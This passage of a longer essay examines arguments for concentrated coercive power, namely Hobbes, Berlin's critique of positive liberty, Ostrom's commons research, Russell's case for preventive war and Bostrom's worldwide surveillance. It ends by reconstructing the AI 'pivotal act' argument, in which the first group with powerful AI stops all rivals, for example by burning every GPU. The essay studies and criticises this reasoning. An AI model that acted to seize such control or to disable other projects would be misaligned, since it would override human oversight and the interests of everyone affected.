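Hobbes knew that critics would appeal to experience, and he answered that making a state follows rules, as arithmetic and geometry do, and does not depend on practice alone, as tennis does. Reading Euclid had converted him to geometric reasoning, and he trusted his derivation more than the historical record, even though the nearby Dutch Republic was a counterexample.

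### Berlin and the true self

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, gave the lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* in 1958. He distinguished two things that people mean by freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains them with an image of doors: negative liberty is a matter of how many doors are open to a person, and positive liberty is closer to going through the right doors for the right reasons. Berlin thought that both ideas answered real needs. He also thought that positive liberty had more often ended up justifying its opposite, by a route like this one:

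1. To be free is to be one's own master.
2. Everybody has a rational self and a lower self full of impulses, and is his own master only when the rational self rules.
3. The aims of all rational selves fit together in one harmonious pattern.
4. Some wise people can see this pattern better than others, so they know what everybody's rational self wants.
5. So when the wise force a man to follow the pattern, they make him do what he really wants.
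6. A man who does what he really wants is free.
7. So the wise can force everybody to obey them and leave everybody free.

Berlin found parts of this argument in Rousseau, Fichte and Hegel, among others. In some versions the true self belongs to a nation, church, class or state rather than to the individual, and that group claims to free its members by making them obey.

Berlin did not think that all the steps were valid. He says the two ideas of liberty grew apart "not always by logically reputable steps". His clearest example concerns lines 5 and 6. Somebody may force me to do something for my own good, and I may even have more freedom afterwards, but it is a different claim that, because it is for my good, nobody has forced me at all. Berlin calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what a man would choose if he were wiser as what he does choose. He adds that people could play the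 same trick with negative liberty, by redefining who counts as the person others must not obstruct.

He treats the most careful version of the argument, which he associates with Kant and the rationalists, differently. He follows it to despotism by the best and the wisest, and then asks whether there is "something amiss in the premisses of the argument". He has not yet named a premise, and only the conclusion has made him suspicious. He is rejecting the argument because of its conclusion, or at least beginning to, and he goes straight on to look for the fault.

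Berlin lists four assumptions. The first is that all people have one true purpose, which is to direct themselves by reason. The second is that the ends of all rational beings fit a single harmonious pattern, which some people see more clearly than others. The third is that all conflict comes from a failure of reason, so fully rational people would never clash. The fourth is that once everybody is rational, they will obey the laws of their own nature, and so be wholly law-abiding and wholly free.

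The harmonious pattern matters most. If it exists, a subject who disagrees with a wise ruler has made a mistake, like a pupil who gets a sum wrong. Berlin begins the lecture by observing that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and experts can answer those. He quotes the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who asked why we should allow free thinking in morals and politics if we don't allow it in chemistry. Without the pattern, somebody has to choose between ends that cannot all be achieved, and we can't tell from knowledge alone who that should be.

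Berlin doubts the pattern for a reason that doesn't depend on his horror at despotism. In ordinary life, people find that things they value for their own sake conflict. A judge who shows mercy to one offender may be unfair to another who got none, and a society that lets parents spend what they like on their children's schooling gives up some equality.

### How well Berlin's diagnosis worked

Berlin claimed only that nobody can demonstrate the argument's four assumptions and that they may well be false. A believer in the harmonious pattern can say that mercy and fairness would stop conflicting if we understood both properly. No evidence supports that reply, but, as with del Rio's coin, the lack of evidence doesn't make it false. Berlin has therefore refuted the argument without proving any of its premises false.

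Denying the pattern doesn't establish freedom either. The British philosopher John Gray, who admired Berlin, pointed out that if reason cannot rank mercy, equality and liberty, it cannot rank liberty first. Berlin's opponent claimed to know the answer, but a despot could instead argue that since no ranking is correct, somebody has to impose one, and it may as well be him.

In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor defended the argument's early lines. In his example, if an irrational fear of public speaking keeps a man out of a career he would love, he lacks freedom in a sense that matters, although nobody stands in his way. So people have desires that they would be freer without. Taylor thought one can accept this without accepting that some official knows which desires those are. If he is right, lines 1 and 2 are harmless and the fault is in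 a later line.

An everyday case shows what lines 4 to 7 leave out. A woman going to a party gives her car keys to a friend and tells him not to return them until morning. At midnight she demands them and he refuses. He is forcing her to do what her sober self wants, and most people would approve. But she chose him and told him what she wanted, and the arrangement ends in the morning. In lines 4 to 7, nobody chose the wise, and their authority has no set end.

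A person also does not become his own master by obeying somebody else's reason. Kant believed in the rational self as firmly as anyone Berlin discusses, and Berlin quotes him as calling paternalism "the greatest despotism imaginable". A critic can follow Kant and reject line 6 while accepting every line before it. The argument therefore has at least two weak points, and the one Berlin treats as most important is not the easiest to attack.

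### From a pasture to iron government

In 1968 the American ecologist Garrett Hardin published *The Tragedy of the Commons* in the journal *Science*. He asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herder who adds a cow gets the whole profit from it, while all the herders share the damage to the grass. So each of them keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin meant this chiefly as a warning about population growth, and recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The political scientist William Ophuls and the economist Robert Heilbroner went further in the next few years. Combined, their reasoning looks like this:

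1. People who share a resource each gain by taking more of it, and spread the cost over everyone.
2. So if nothing restrains them, they will destroy it.
3. They cannot restrain themselves, because each would gain by breaking any agreement.
4. So only force from outside can save the resource.
5. People cannot survive without such resources.
6. So they need a government with great coercive power.

Ostrom (1990) collects these conclusions in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*. Ophuls wrote in 1973 that the case for "government with major coercive powers is overwhelming". Heilbroner thought in 1974 that "iron governments", perhaps military ones, would be necessary. By 1978 Hardin too was writing that people had to answer to a coercive force outside themselves, which he called Leviathan, after Hobbes.

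Line 6 does not yet mention despotism. A fisheries inspector may have the power to seize boats and still answer to a court. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who later won a Nobel prize for this work, instead attacked the claim that force had to come from outside. She began by expressing the argument in numbers.

### What the ruler has to know

Suppose two herders share a meadow, and each can keep to his share or overgraze. The table gives a herder's profit in Ostrom's examples with no authority, with one that fines overgrazers 2 units and always judges correctly, and with one that judges each herder correctly only 70 per cent of the time.

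| What the herders do | No authority | Perfect authority | Authority right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to their share | 10 | 10 | 9.4 |
| He keeps to it, the other overgrazes | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |
| He overgrazes, the other keeps to it | 11 | 9 | 9.6 |
| Both overgraze | 0 | −2 | −1.4 |

With no authority, a herder does better by overgrazing whatever the other does. He gets 11 instead of 10 if the other holds back, and 0 instead of −1 if the other overgrazes. Both therefore overgraze and get 0, though they could have had 10 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The perfect authority solves it by cutting the payoff for overgrazing from 11 to 9, which is less than the 10 for holding back.

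The fallible authority leaves the herders worse off than they were with no government. It fines innocent herders 30 per cent of the time and lets overgrazers off equally often. Overgrazing pays 9.6, against 9.4 for restraint, so both herders overgraze and each ends with −1.4.

The threshold follows from the gain of 1 unit that a herder gets by overgrazing. If the authority is right with probability *p*, it fines an overgrazer 2*p* on average and an innocent herder 2(1 − *p*). Restraint pays only if the difference is greater than the gain:

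2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 1, so *p* > 0.75

An ignorant ruler could try harsher fines. With a fine of 10, by the same calculation, he needs to be right only 55 per cent of the time. But at that accuracy he fines innocent herders 45 per cent of the time, and if he keeps the money, restraint leaves them 5.5 units instead of 10. With a fine of 20 he needs to be right only 52.5 per cent of the time, but at that accuracy the herders keep just half a unit, and nearly all the gain from saving the grass goes to him.

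So line 6 needs the unstated premise that the ruler is well informed. He must know how many animals the meadow can feed and who is overgrazing, and Ostrom adds that he must learn this at no cost. He also has to rely on inspectors, who may also need to be monitored.

The other mistake is in line 3. In Ostrom's last game, the herders negotiate before they graze and pay somebody to enforce the contract they agree on. Either can refuse a bad contract, so neither can end up with less than the 0 he would get without one. Both gain as long as each herder's share of the enforcement cost is less than 10. The prisoners in the original dilemma cannot make such a contract, because the district attorney has locked them up and made the rules. Many people who share a pasture can talk to one another and change the rules, and Ostrom argues that writers on the commons assumed without checking that they could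 not.

### Fishers, farmers and foresters

In the early 1970s about a hundred fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative began experimenting with rules, and after more than ten years they had a system that worked. Every September the fishers list the usable sites and draw lots for them. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, then one west every day until May, so everyone gets a turn at the good places. Nobody needs to hire inspectors. A fisher with a good site arrives early and finds any intruder there, and the others support him because they will want the same protection on their own good days. The fishers settle the few violations in the coffeehouse.

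Alanya does not show that people can do without a state. National law gave the cooperative authority over local arrangements, and the fishers deposit their list with the mayor and the police. But the state that helped them had limited powers and left the rules to the fishers, who knew where the fish were. Officials would have needed years of fishing there to draw the same map.

Governments that took more control often did worse. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Villages that had limited the use of their forests lost the legal right to do so, and governments could not afford enough guards. *Reflections on the commons* adds that foresters' pay was so low that many took bribes. Forests once under village rules became open to anyone. In Nepal, a study of more than a hundred irrigation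 systems found that farmers' own works of mud, rock and timber produced better harvests than modern concrete ones run by government agencies.

### Covenants with and without a sword

Field cases leave the causes uncertain, because the communities that organised themselves may have differed in other ways from those that did not. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) therefore tested Hobbes's claim about words and swords in the laboratory. It compared groups whose members could make promises, punish one another, or do both.

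In each round, every participant anonymously divided some tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a common pool whose return fell when the group put too much into it. Standard game theory predicts that talking will make no difference, since nobody enforces the promises, and that nobody will pay to fine others. Ostrom later summarised the yields from this line of experiments, mostly from a 1994 book by the same team, as percentages of the maximum that the groups could have earned.

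| What the participants could do | With 10 tokens each | With 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 37% | −3% |
| Talk before each round | Close to 100% | 62% |
| Pay to fine one another, without talking | Not tested | 39%, with the gain lost to fees and fines |
| Talk once, then fine | Not tested | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Agree on a plan and on their own fines | Not tested | 93% |
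| The same, but the group failed to agree | Not tested | 56% |

Promises alone worked far better than Hobbes's line 3 implies. In the groups with 10 tokens, people broke their promises in only 19 of 368 opportunities. When somebody cheated, the others could not tell who, so they complained aloud about the unknown offender, and many offenders then went back to the agreement. Fines alone accomplished little, and some people who had been punished used fines to take revenge.

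Hobbes was partly right, though. With 25 tokens, people had a greater temptation to break their promises and broke 13 per cent of them. Talk combined with fines also worked better than talk alone. Groups that chose their own fines did best. Four of six groups managed this, and their members broke the agreement 4 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in the other two. Those four may have been more cooperative to begin with.

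In a later experiment, participants moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. Here too, talking helped much more than costly fines, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

In effect, the experimenters acted as a ruler, because they collected every fine without error and stopped anyone from leaving with the money. The participants also risked only a few dollars. So the results count against the claim that people never keep promises without an outside power to punish them, but they are weaker evidence about what people do when keeping a promise could get them killed, which was the case that worried Hobbes.

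Ostrom accepted that users sometimes fail. In some groups, people cannot talk or do not trust one another, and in others a few powerful members profit from the waste. The billions of people who share the atmosphere cannot all meet face to face. Ostrom thought such cases needed larger institutions on top of the local ones, with no single centre directing them all. *The Drama of the Commons* (National Academies, 2002), which summarises thirty years of this research, similarly reports that the tragedy's seemingly inescapable logic depends on assumptions about people's motives, the rules they live under, and the resource. Hardin conceded in 1998 that his worst mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged".

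### Who rejected the conclusion first

The English limited their kings' powers in 1689, before philosophers had settled line 5 of Hobbes's argument, which Hampton and Kavka were still working on in 1986. The fishers at Alanya began their experiments at about the time Heilbroner was writing about iron governments. They had not found a flaw in the theory of the commons, and probably had not heard of it. In both cases people were right to reject the conclusion before anyone had fully explained what was wrong with the argument, and the institutions they built became evidence for that explanation. Berlin worked back from the conclusion to the premises by himself, in one lecture.

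Finding the fault was still useful because it showed how much of each argument could be kept. Someone who only hates Hobbes's conclusion may also reject his first four lines and conclude that people would live peacefully without government. Kavka keeps those lines and rejects the fifth. Taylor similarly kept self-mastery as a sensible aim but rejected other people's claim to exercise it on our behalf.

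Finding the false premise had a more practical benefit in the case of the commons. Ophuls and Heilbroner's arguments for iron governments rested on the premise that people who use a resource cannot govern it, and so did the policy of nationalising forests. Nationalising a forest is not despotism and revolts hardly anyone, so a critic who rejected Ophuls and Heilbroner because of their conclusions would have had no objection to it. Only an attack on the shared premise gave anyone a reason to leave the villagers in charge.

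The three arguments also go wrong in a similar place. Each describes a weakness in ordinary people and then a ruler who seems not to have it. In Hobbes's argument, people who cannot trust one another with power can trust the sovereign with all of it. In Berlin's reconstruction everybody has a lower self, but the lower selves of the wise never come up. Ostrom noticed the same thing in the theories she opposed, which assume that the users of a resource are selfish and short-sighted but that officials look after the public interest. Stavrogin raised this problem when he asked Verhovensky whether he was exempting himself.

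Hobbes at least saw the difficulty and argued that the king's interest and the people's coincide. A proponent who has outside evidence that the ruler is different can escape this objection. The three cases are not a fair sample, since critics had already found faults in all of them. A fault that no one has found yet could be in a different part of an argument.

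## From the atomic bomb to worldwide surveillance

Hobbes held that people with no common power over them live in a state of war. In *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945), Bertrand Russell said much the same about states. He was still writing the essay when he learned that the United States had dropped a second atomic bomb, on Nagasaki. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Russia and the British Empire will soon make atomic bombs of their own.
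2. While states remain free to fight, they will sooner or later go to war again.
3. A war with atomic bombs on both sides will destroy civilisation.
4. So either war or civilisation must end.
5. Only an authority with the sole power to make the bombs, and with armed forces to guard them, can end war.
6. States will not set up such an authority voluntarily.
7. For a few years the United States will be strong enough to make the others disarm.
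8. Even a war or two fought for that purpose would be less bad than the end of civilisation.
9. So the United States ought to make the others disarm while it can.

Russell expected an atomic war to wipe out every large city, laboratory and seat of government, and to leave small farming communities like those of the Dark Ages. He thought a voluntary international authority, which Louis Greenspan of the Russell Editorial Project compares to a Hobbesian contract among nations, would be best but utopian. He considered American coercion less desirable but still preferable to "the total obliteration of civilized life", and feared that respect for international justice would stop Washington from trying it. He expected the authority to be irresistible and any revolts against it to be brief, but he did not discuss in the essay who could check it or dismiss its leaders.

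He defended line 5 again in a lecture in December 1947. According to The Spectator (1947), he said that resolutions outlawing the bomb were futile. He thought international inspectors might stop countries from making bombs in peacetime, but that only a world government with a monopoly of major weapons could stop them in wartime.

### What Russell said about it later

On 1 September 1945, two weeks after the essay appeared, Russell wrote to his friend Gamel Brenan that preventive war was the only way to save the world, but that he would never advocate it. A chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre records the letter. Over the next three years he came close to advocating such a war. Perkins (1994) interprets him as urging the West to attack the Soviet Union unless it agreed, under threat of war, to international controls, rather than to attack immediately or soon. Russell hoped that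 the threat would be enough.

In 1953 Russell said that communists had invented the story that he had supported a preventive war. In a BBC interview in 1959 he admitted that it was true and said he did not repent of it. He explained that he had expected the Soviets to give way, but that nobody can threaten war without being ready to carry out the threat. He thought line 7 no longer held once both sides had the bomb, so he saw no conflict with his later campaign for nuclear disarmament. He still accepted line 5, and in *Has man a future?* (Russell, 1961) he maintained that a stable peace needs a world government.

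Line 8 was weak even in 1946. Russell predicted that the wars would be brief and end in decisive American victory, but the United States then had only about ten bombs, and the Soviet army was already in Germany.

### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

Russell also expected the danger to come quickly. In March 1947 he said on the BBC that people would be "extremely optimistic" to allow twenty years for preventive measures, according to the newspaper report *Britain's Fate in Atomic War*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. By 2026 rival states had held nuclear weapons for 77 years without a world government or a nuclear war.

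Getting through 77 years without a nuclear war does not prove that line 2 was false. The table gives the chance of avoiding one for 77 years, and for 500, at different yearly risks.

| Risk each year | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of 500 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 61% |
| 1% | 46% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 2% | Practically none |
| 10% | 0.03% | Practically none |

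Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war all but refute an estimate that the risk is 10 per cent a year. But suppose somebody in 1949 thought annual risks of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely. They should still give the higher figure about one chance in three, and at that rate a nuclear war within five centuries is almost certain. Line 2 sets no deadline beyond "sooner or later", so the record is only weak evidence against it.

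Near misses suggest that the risk of nuclear war was serious. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) cites one estimate, from a dataset of such incidents, that war between the superpowers was more likely than not. It also cites President Kennedy's belief that the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war was between one in three and one in two. Other scholars, such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was always very low.

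The peaceful decades count more heavily against line 9. Russell wanted the United States to use force at once because he thought there was no time for anything else. Even at 1 per cent a year, there was time to try other things, and governments did. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had enough well-protected weapons, many of them on submarines, to retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain much by striking first. Deterrence was not the authority Russell thought necessary, and nobody knows how long it will keep working.

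### The urn of inventions

Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can produce. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, asks what would have happened if it had taken only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and governments could not have confiscated all the glass. Sooner or later someone would have destroyed a city out of hatred or curiosity, or for ransom, and hundreds of others might have done the same.

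He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black one is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks luck explains why nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and nobody could put one back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

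The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems of cooperation between states, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

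He then distinguishes four ways in which a technology could bring about devastation.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few who want it can cause it | The bomb made of glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | Arsenals that an enemy could wipe out by striking first |
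| 2b | Huge numbers of people each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3 |
| 0 | Nobody means any harm, but the technology has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that turns the planet into a strange form of matter |

Russell worried about Type 2a, in which powerful states have both the means and the incentive to cause mass destruction. Type 2b is the problem of Hardin's overgrazed pasture on a planetary scale, in which many people each gain from doing a little damage and the total is devastating. Type 1, in which a small group or even one person can cause mass destruction, is the newest problem, because deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying.

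Bostrom considers four remedies. Halting all technological development is unrealistic, and he thinks it would be a catastrophe in itself. Changing people's motives could help when only a few states or laboratories hold the dangerous technology, but it can't be relied on when a single person anywhere could end civilisation. That leaves preventive policing effective enough to stop almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and a global authority able to make states cooperate on the gravest matters. Policing mainly addresses Type 1, and the authority mainly addresses Types 2a and 2b. Some dangers need both, since a state might refuse to watch its own citizens.

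As an extreme example of such policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. If it detects something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station looks at the recording and can ask for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

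### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes that surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of dangers, and that this is "a considerable reason in favor" of them. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Some critics have wrongly attributed to him the claim that even a small probability requires governments to watch everybody on earth all the time.

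Reasons against a policy can outweigh a reason for it. Suppose worldwide surveillance would prevent 100 units of harm if the world is vulnerable, and would cause 20 units of harm either way. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the world is vulnerable, surveillance would prevent an expected 10 units of harm and is a mistake. At 30 per cent, it would prevent an expected 30 units and is justified. Bostrom gives neither the probability nor the amount of harm surveillance would cause. He says his paper offers "no judgment about the overall balance", and he lists dangers of surveillance, including that despots could become safe from rebellion and majorities could force their opinions on everyone.

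The critics' mistake is understandable. In the summary for policymakers on the first page, Bostrom claims that a general capacity to deal with easily made weapons of mass destruction would *need* worldwide surveillance in real time, in some cases before anyone invents the weapon. Someone can say that a patient needs an operation to be completely safe and still leave open whether complete safety is worth the operation, but a hurried reader may take Bostrom's claim as advice. He also says almost nothing about how likely the dangers of surveillance are, because he thinks they are already well known.

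The astronomer Milan Ćirković also discusses the misreading in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He cites a 2023 article by Hobson and Corry as an example and replies that the powers Bostrom considers grow only in proportion to the threat.

### The premises that the full argument needs

A person who did want to recommend worldwide surveillance would need something like this:

1. Technology will one day let small groups devastate civilisation with materials that anybody can get.
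2. Some people who are able to do it will want to.
3. Defences such as vaccines will not save civilisation from them.
4. Controls on particular laboratories, materials or lines of research will not stop them.
5. Surveillance of everybody, everywhere, would stop them.
6. It would do less harm than the devastation.
7. Governments cannot wait until the danger appears before they build it.
8. Governments ought to prevent devastation by the only means that will work, if those means do less harm than the devastation.
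9. So governments ought to build worldwide surveillance now.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts line 1. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he acknowledges that Bostrom doesn't claim our world is vulnerable. But many people in the technology industry were then warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, computer hacking and so on, and Hanson had yet to see data showing such a trend for any of these harms. As with del Rio's coin, a lack of evidence for line 1 is a reason to be undecided about it, not to deny it. The lack of evidence counts for a little more if people have looked for the trend and should have found it by now. Even then, past trends are a poor guide to sudden inventions, the kind Bostrom has in mind.

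### How many attackers, and who stops them

Critics of line 2 point out that very few people want mass destruction for its own sake. Terrorists usually want something else as well, so governments can sometimes bargain with them. Cults that want the world to end are small, and few of their members are competent biologists.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If only one in a thousand of them has the necessary skill, at least eight people could act. Eight people with a city-destroying bomb each would do terrible harm without devastating civilisation, but one person would be enough to devastate it with a germ that could kill billions after a single release. The objection is therefore good against versions of line 1 about weapons like the bomb, but nearly useless against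 versions about weapons like the germ.

For the same reason, reducing the number of would-be attackers may help less than one might expect. Suppose the number needed to devastate civilisation is somewhere between one and ten thousand, and each factor of ten in that range is equally likely. The chance that 8,000 attackers are enough is then about 98 per cent, and halving their number lowers it only to about 90 per cent. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the number might reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

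Critics of line 3 think that defences can keep pace with new threats. Better masks, cheaper vaccines and stronger immune systems would protect people from a new germ without surveillance. Some want technology to develop faster, so that defences arrive alongside dangers. If the urn holds one deadly ball and one antidote, a person who draws both together is safe, but a person who draws them one at a time has an even chance of getting the deadly one first.

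The last step is wrong because an antidote protects people only once they have received it. An attacker has to release a germ only once, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people before then. Faster research may speed up the invention of a vaccine more than it speeds up vaccinating everybody. Bostrom himself suggests speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the antidote comes first. But he also defines a black ball as something that devastates civilisation by default, so a critic who expects a vaccine to work in time is denying that this germ is a black ball. This is a fair objection to line 1, and evidence about vaccines is relevant to it.

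### Narrower controls

Bostrom himself makes much of the case against line 4. He suggests that governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a machine for it. He recommends starting with measures like these. His only caveat is that they would protect against some black balls but not others, and perhaps not for long.

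Ćirković goes further and proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. It would show what each invention depends on and where the dangerous ones are, so that researchers could avoid them. He thinks Bostrom gives up too easily on controlling invention at its source, and compares him to a driver who despairs of repairing a car because it has thousands of parts. A mechanic can repair it without knowing every part, by knowing roughly which ones do what.

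Mechanics, however, learn on cars that already exist. Ćirković admits that the task is very complex, and answers that experts have often wrongly called things impossible. This is true, but it shows only that the map might be possible, and nobody can use it until it is drawn. A good map would also show attackers where to look. And if it worked, somebody would still have to keep every laboratory away from the marked places, which could itself take a good deal of surveillance. Ćirković offers the map as an addition to Bostrom's remedies, not a refutation of them, and that seems right. Line 4 needs the claim that narrower controls won't be enough, which is stronger than saying that nobody has shown they will be, and nobody has established the stronger claim.

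### Eight million false alarms

Line 5 depends on a system that can pick out 8,000 attackers among 8 billion people. Suppose it flags every attacker and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It would then flag about 8 million innocent people, a thousand for every attacker.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people for each attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |
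| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 1 |

Bostrom imagines that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people, the police would have to lock up a thousand for every plotter. If it judged everyone afresh each day and its errors were independent, about 31 per cent of innocent people would be flagged at least once a year.

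Punishing people on such evidence gives the innocent little reason to trust the rules, as Ostrom found with an authority that misjudged the herders. But in Bostrom's system, an officer looks at the recording before anyone is punished. If each of 8 million daily flags took ten minutes to check, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could check them all. If they cleared 99.9 per cent of the innocent, about 8,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion each day. So false alarms don't prove line 5 false, but checking them would give officers a daily look into the private lives of millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

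Missed attackers are a harder problem. A system that caught 99 per cent would let 80 through, which is far too many if one of them could kill billions. Lowering the threshold for suspicion would catch more attackers but also flag more innocent people.

Surveillance might also create attackers. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce a significant share of the people who want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien fleet to invade Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković asks for research to test the idea. The effect matters less if surveillance catches most attackers. A system that catches half of them brings no net benefit if it also doubles their number, but one that catches 99 per cent would make things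 worse only if it multiplied them by more than a hundred.

### The watchers

Most critics object most strongly to line 6. Surveillance that shows a government who is building a bomb would also show it which workers are planning a strike. Once the government has paid for the cameras, using them against other crimes costs little, and governments disagree about what counts as a crime. Anyone with bad intentions would want a job at the monitoring station. If one authority ran the whole system, a faction that captured it might never have to give it up, and a permanent tyranny could be about as bad as the devastation the system was meant to prevent.

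Bostrom accepts most of this. He calls such a system, kept ready but unused, "turnkey totalitarianism", and says that building it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He hopes that designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can see a recording, and by hiding names and faces until an investigation needs them. He leaves open how likely this is to work, and line 6 mostly depends on the answer. The safeguard would do little to stop a despot who controlled all of those bodies.

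The proponent may answer that rejecting surveillance now wouldn't secure freedom. Bostrom suggests that a careful project in calm times might forestall a worse one that frightened governments would rush through after an attack. It might, but it might also leave a frightened government with a finished system to use.

This also bears on line 7. Bostrom argues that a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to react, while a reliable system would take many years to build. He points to the Cold War, when decades of effort produced only limited disarmament even though everybody knew about the danger. He also notes that governments did deal with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Russell had argued from a deadline too, and he underestimated how much time there was.

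The word "everywhere" in line 5 raises Russell's other difficulty again. The attack could begin in a single country that refused to watch its citizens, so somebody would have to make that country comply. Bostrom writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose a solution in an emergency. He doesn't recommend this, but it is close to what Russell wanted from the United States in 1945. It would also leave every other country with no check on the power protecting it.

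### Objections that only recoil

Some objections to worldwide surveillance don't identify a false premise in the nine-line argument. The most common is that such surveillance is Orwellian. Bostrom is already aware of the resemblance, since he named his device the "freedom tag" to make readers think of Orwell. Another objection is that nobody should have to live that way. This rejects line 9 without saying what is wrong with the earlier lines, and Bostrom could agree with it, since he never asserts line 9.

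Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that people reason badly about policy when they start from very unlikely disasters. This is a reason to distrust the whole exercise, as one might distrust an argument because it is long, but it doesn't identify a false premise.

The objection that constant surveillance makes people dull and conformist challenges a premise, since it adds to the harm in line 6, but it can't defeat that line on its own. Fifteen per cent of the world's population is 1.2 billion people, and few of them would choose to die to keep the rest from becoming dull and conformist. The risk of tyranny is a much stronger objection to the same line, though it needs an estimate of how likely tyranny is.

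Russell's refusal to advocate preventive war, in his letter to Gamel Brenan, also seems to have been a recoil, which he later overcame. His first reaction now looks better than his argument, since the world got through the next eight decades without the war he thought necessary. However, if the risk was 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through was slightly less than even.

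## Arguments for giving one body control over artificial intelligence

Russell wanted the United States to use its brief lead in atomic weapons to stop everyone else from making them. Some people who fear artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested that the first group to build a powerful and safe system should use its lead in much the same way. They fear superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, and most of all unaligned superintelligence, which would pursue goals its makers did not intend. Their proposal is the "pivotal act" that *The Possessed Machines* called monstrous.

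### What a pivotal act is

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that people need a powerful AI to carry out a pivotal act, some large task that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all kinds of intellectual work. His usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and uses it because it slightly overstates how much power a real pivotal act would take.

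Yudkowsky thinks a safe but weak system would not help, because it would leave everyone else free to build a dangerous one. He guesses that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five more groups will be able to. The leader therefore has to act while it has few rivals.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines the term more widely, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. One example is an AI that copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. In one day they would have about 27 years to work on making AI safe, and they would not rule anybody. Another is preventing every hostile superintelligence, "in the nice case, only temporarily". So the permanent monopoly that *The Possessed Machines* attacks is only one kind of pivotal act.

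Arbital's definition also contains an unstated premise. If a group stopped all its rivals and then tyrannised the world forever, it would not have performed a pivotal act, because the result would be bad. Anyone who says that humanity needs a pivotal act has therefore assumed that the power will be used well. The definition of a "lawful ruler" in chapter two of the imaginary treatise contains the same kind of premise.

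### Supplying the missing premises

*Problems with "The Possessed Machines"* quotes the argument as the anonymous author gives it. If unaligned AI would destroy humanity, and many independent projects make unaligned AI more likely, then preventing independent projects reduces the risk. The LessWrong critic did not know what the hidden premises were. They are hard to find partly because this version stops too early. "Preventing independent projects reduces the risk" is not monstrous, and it doesn't tell anyone to do anything. To reach the conclusion that one group ought to take control, the argument needs something like this:

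1. An unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.
2. If many groups are able to build a superintelligence, one of them will sooner or later build an unaligned one.
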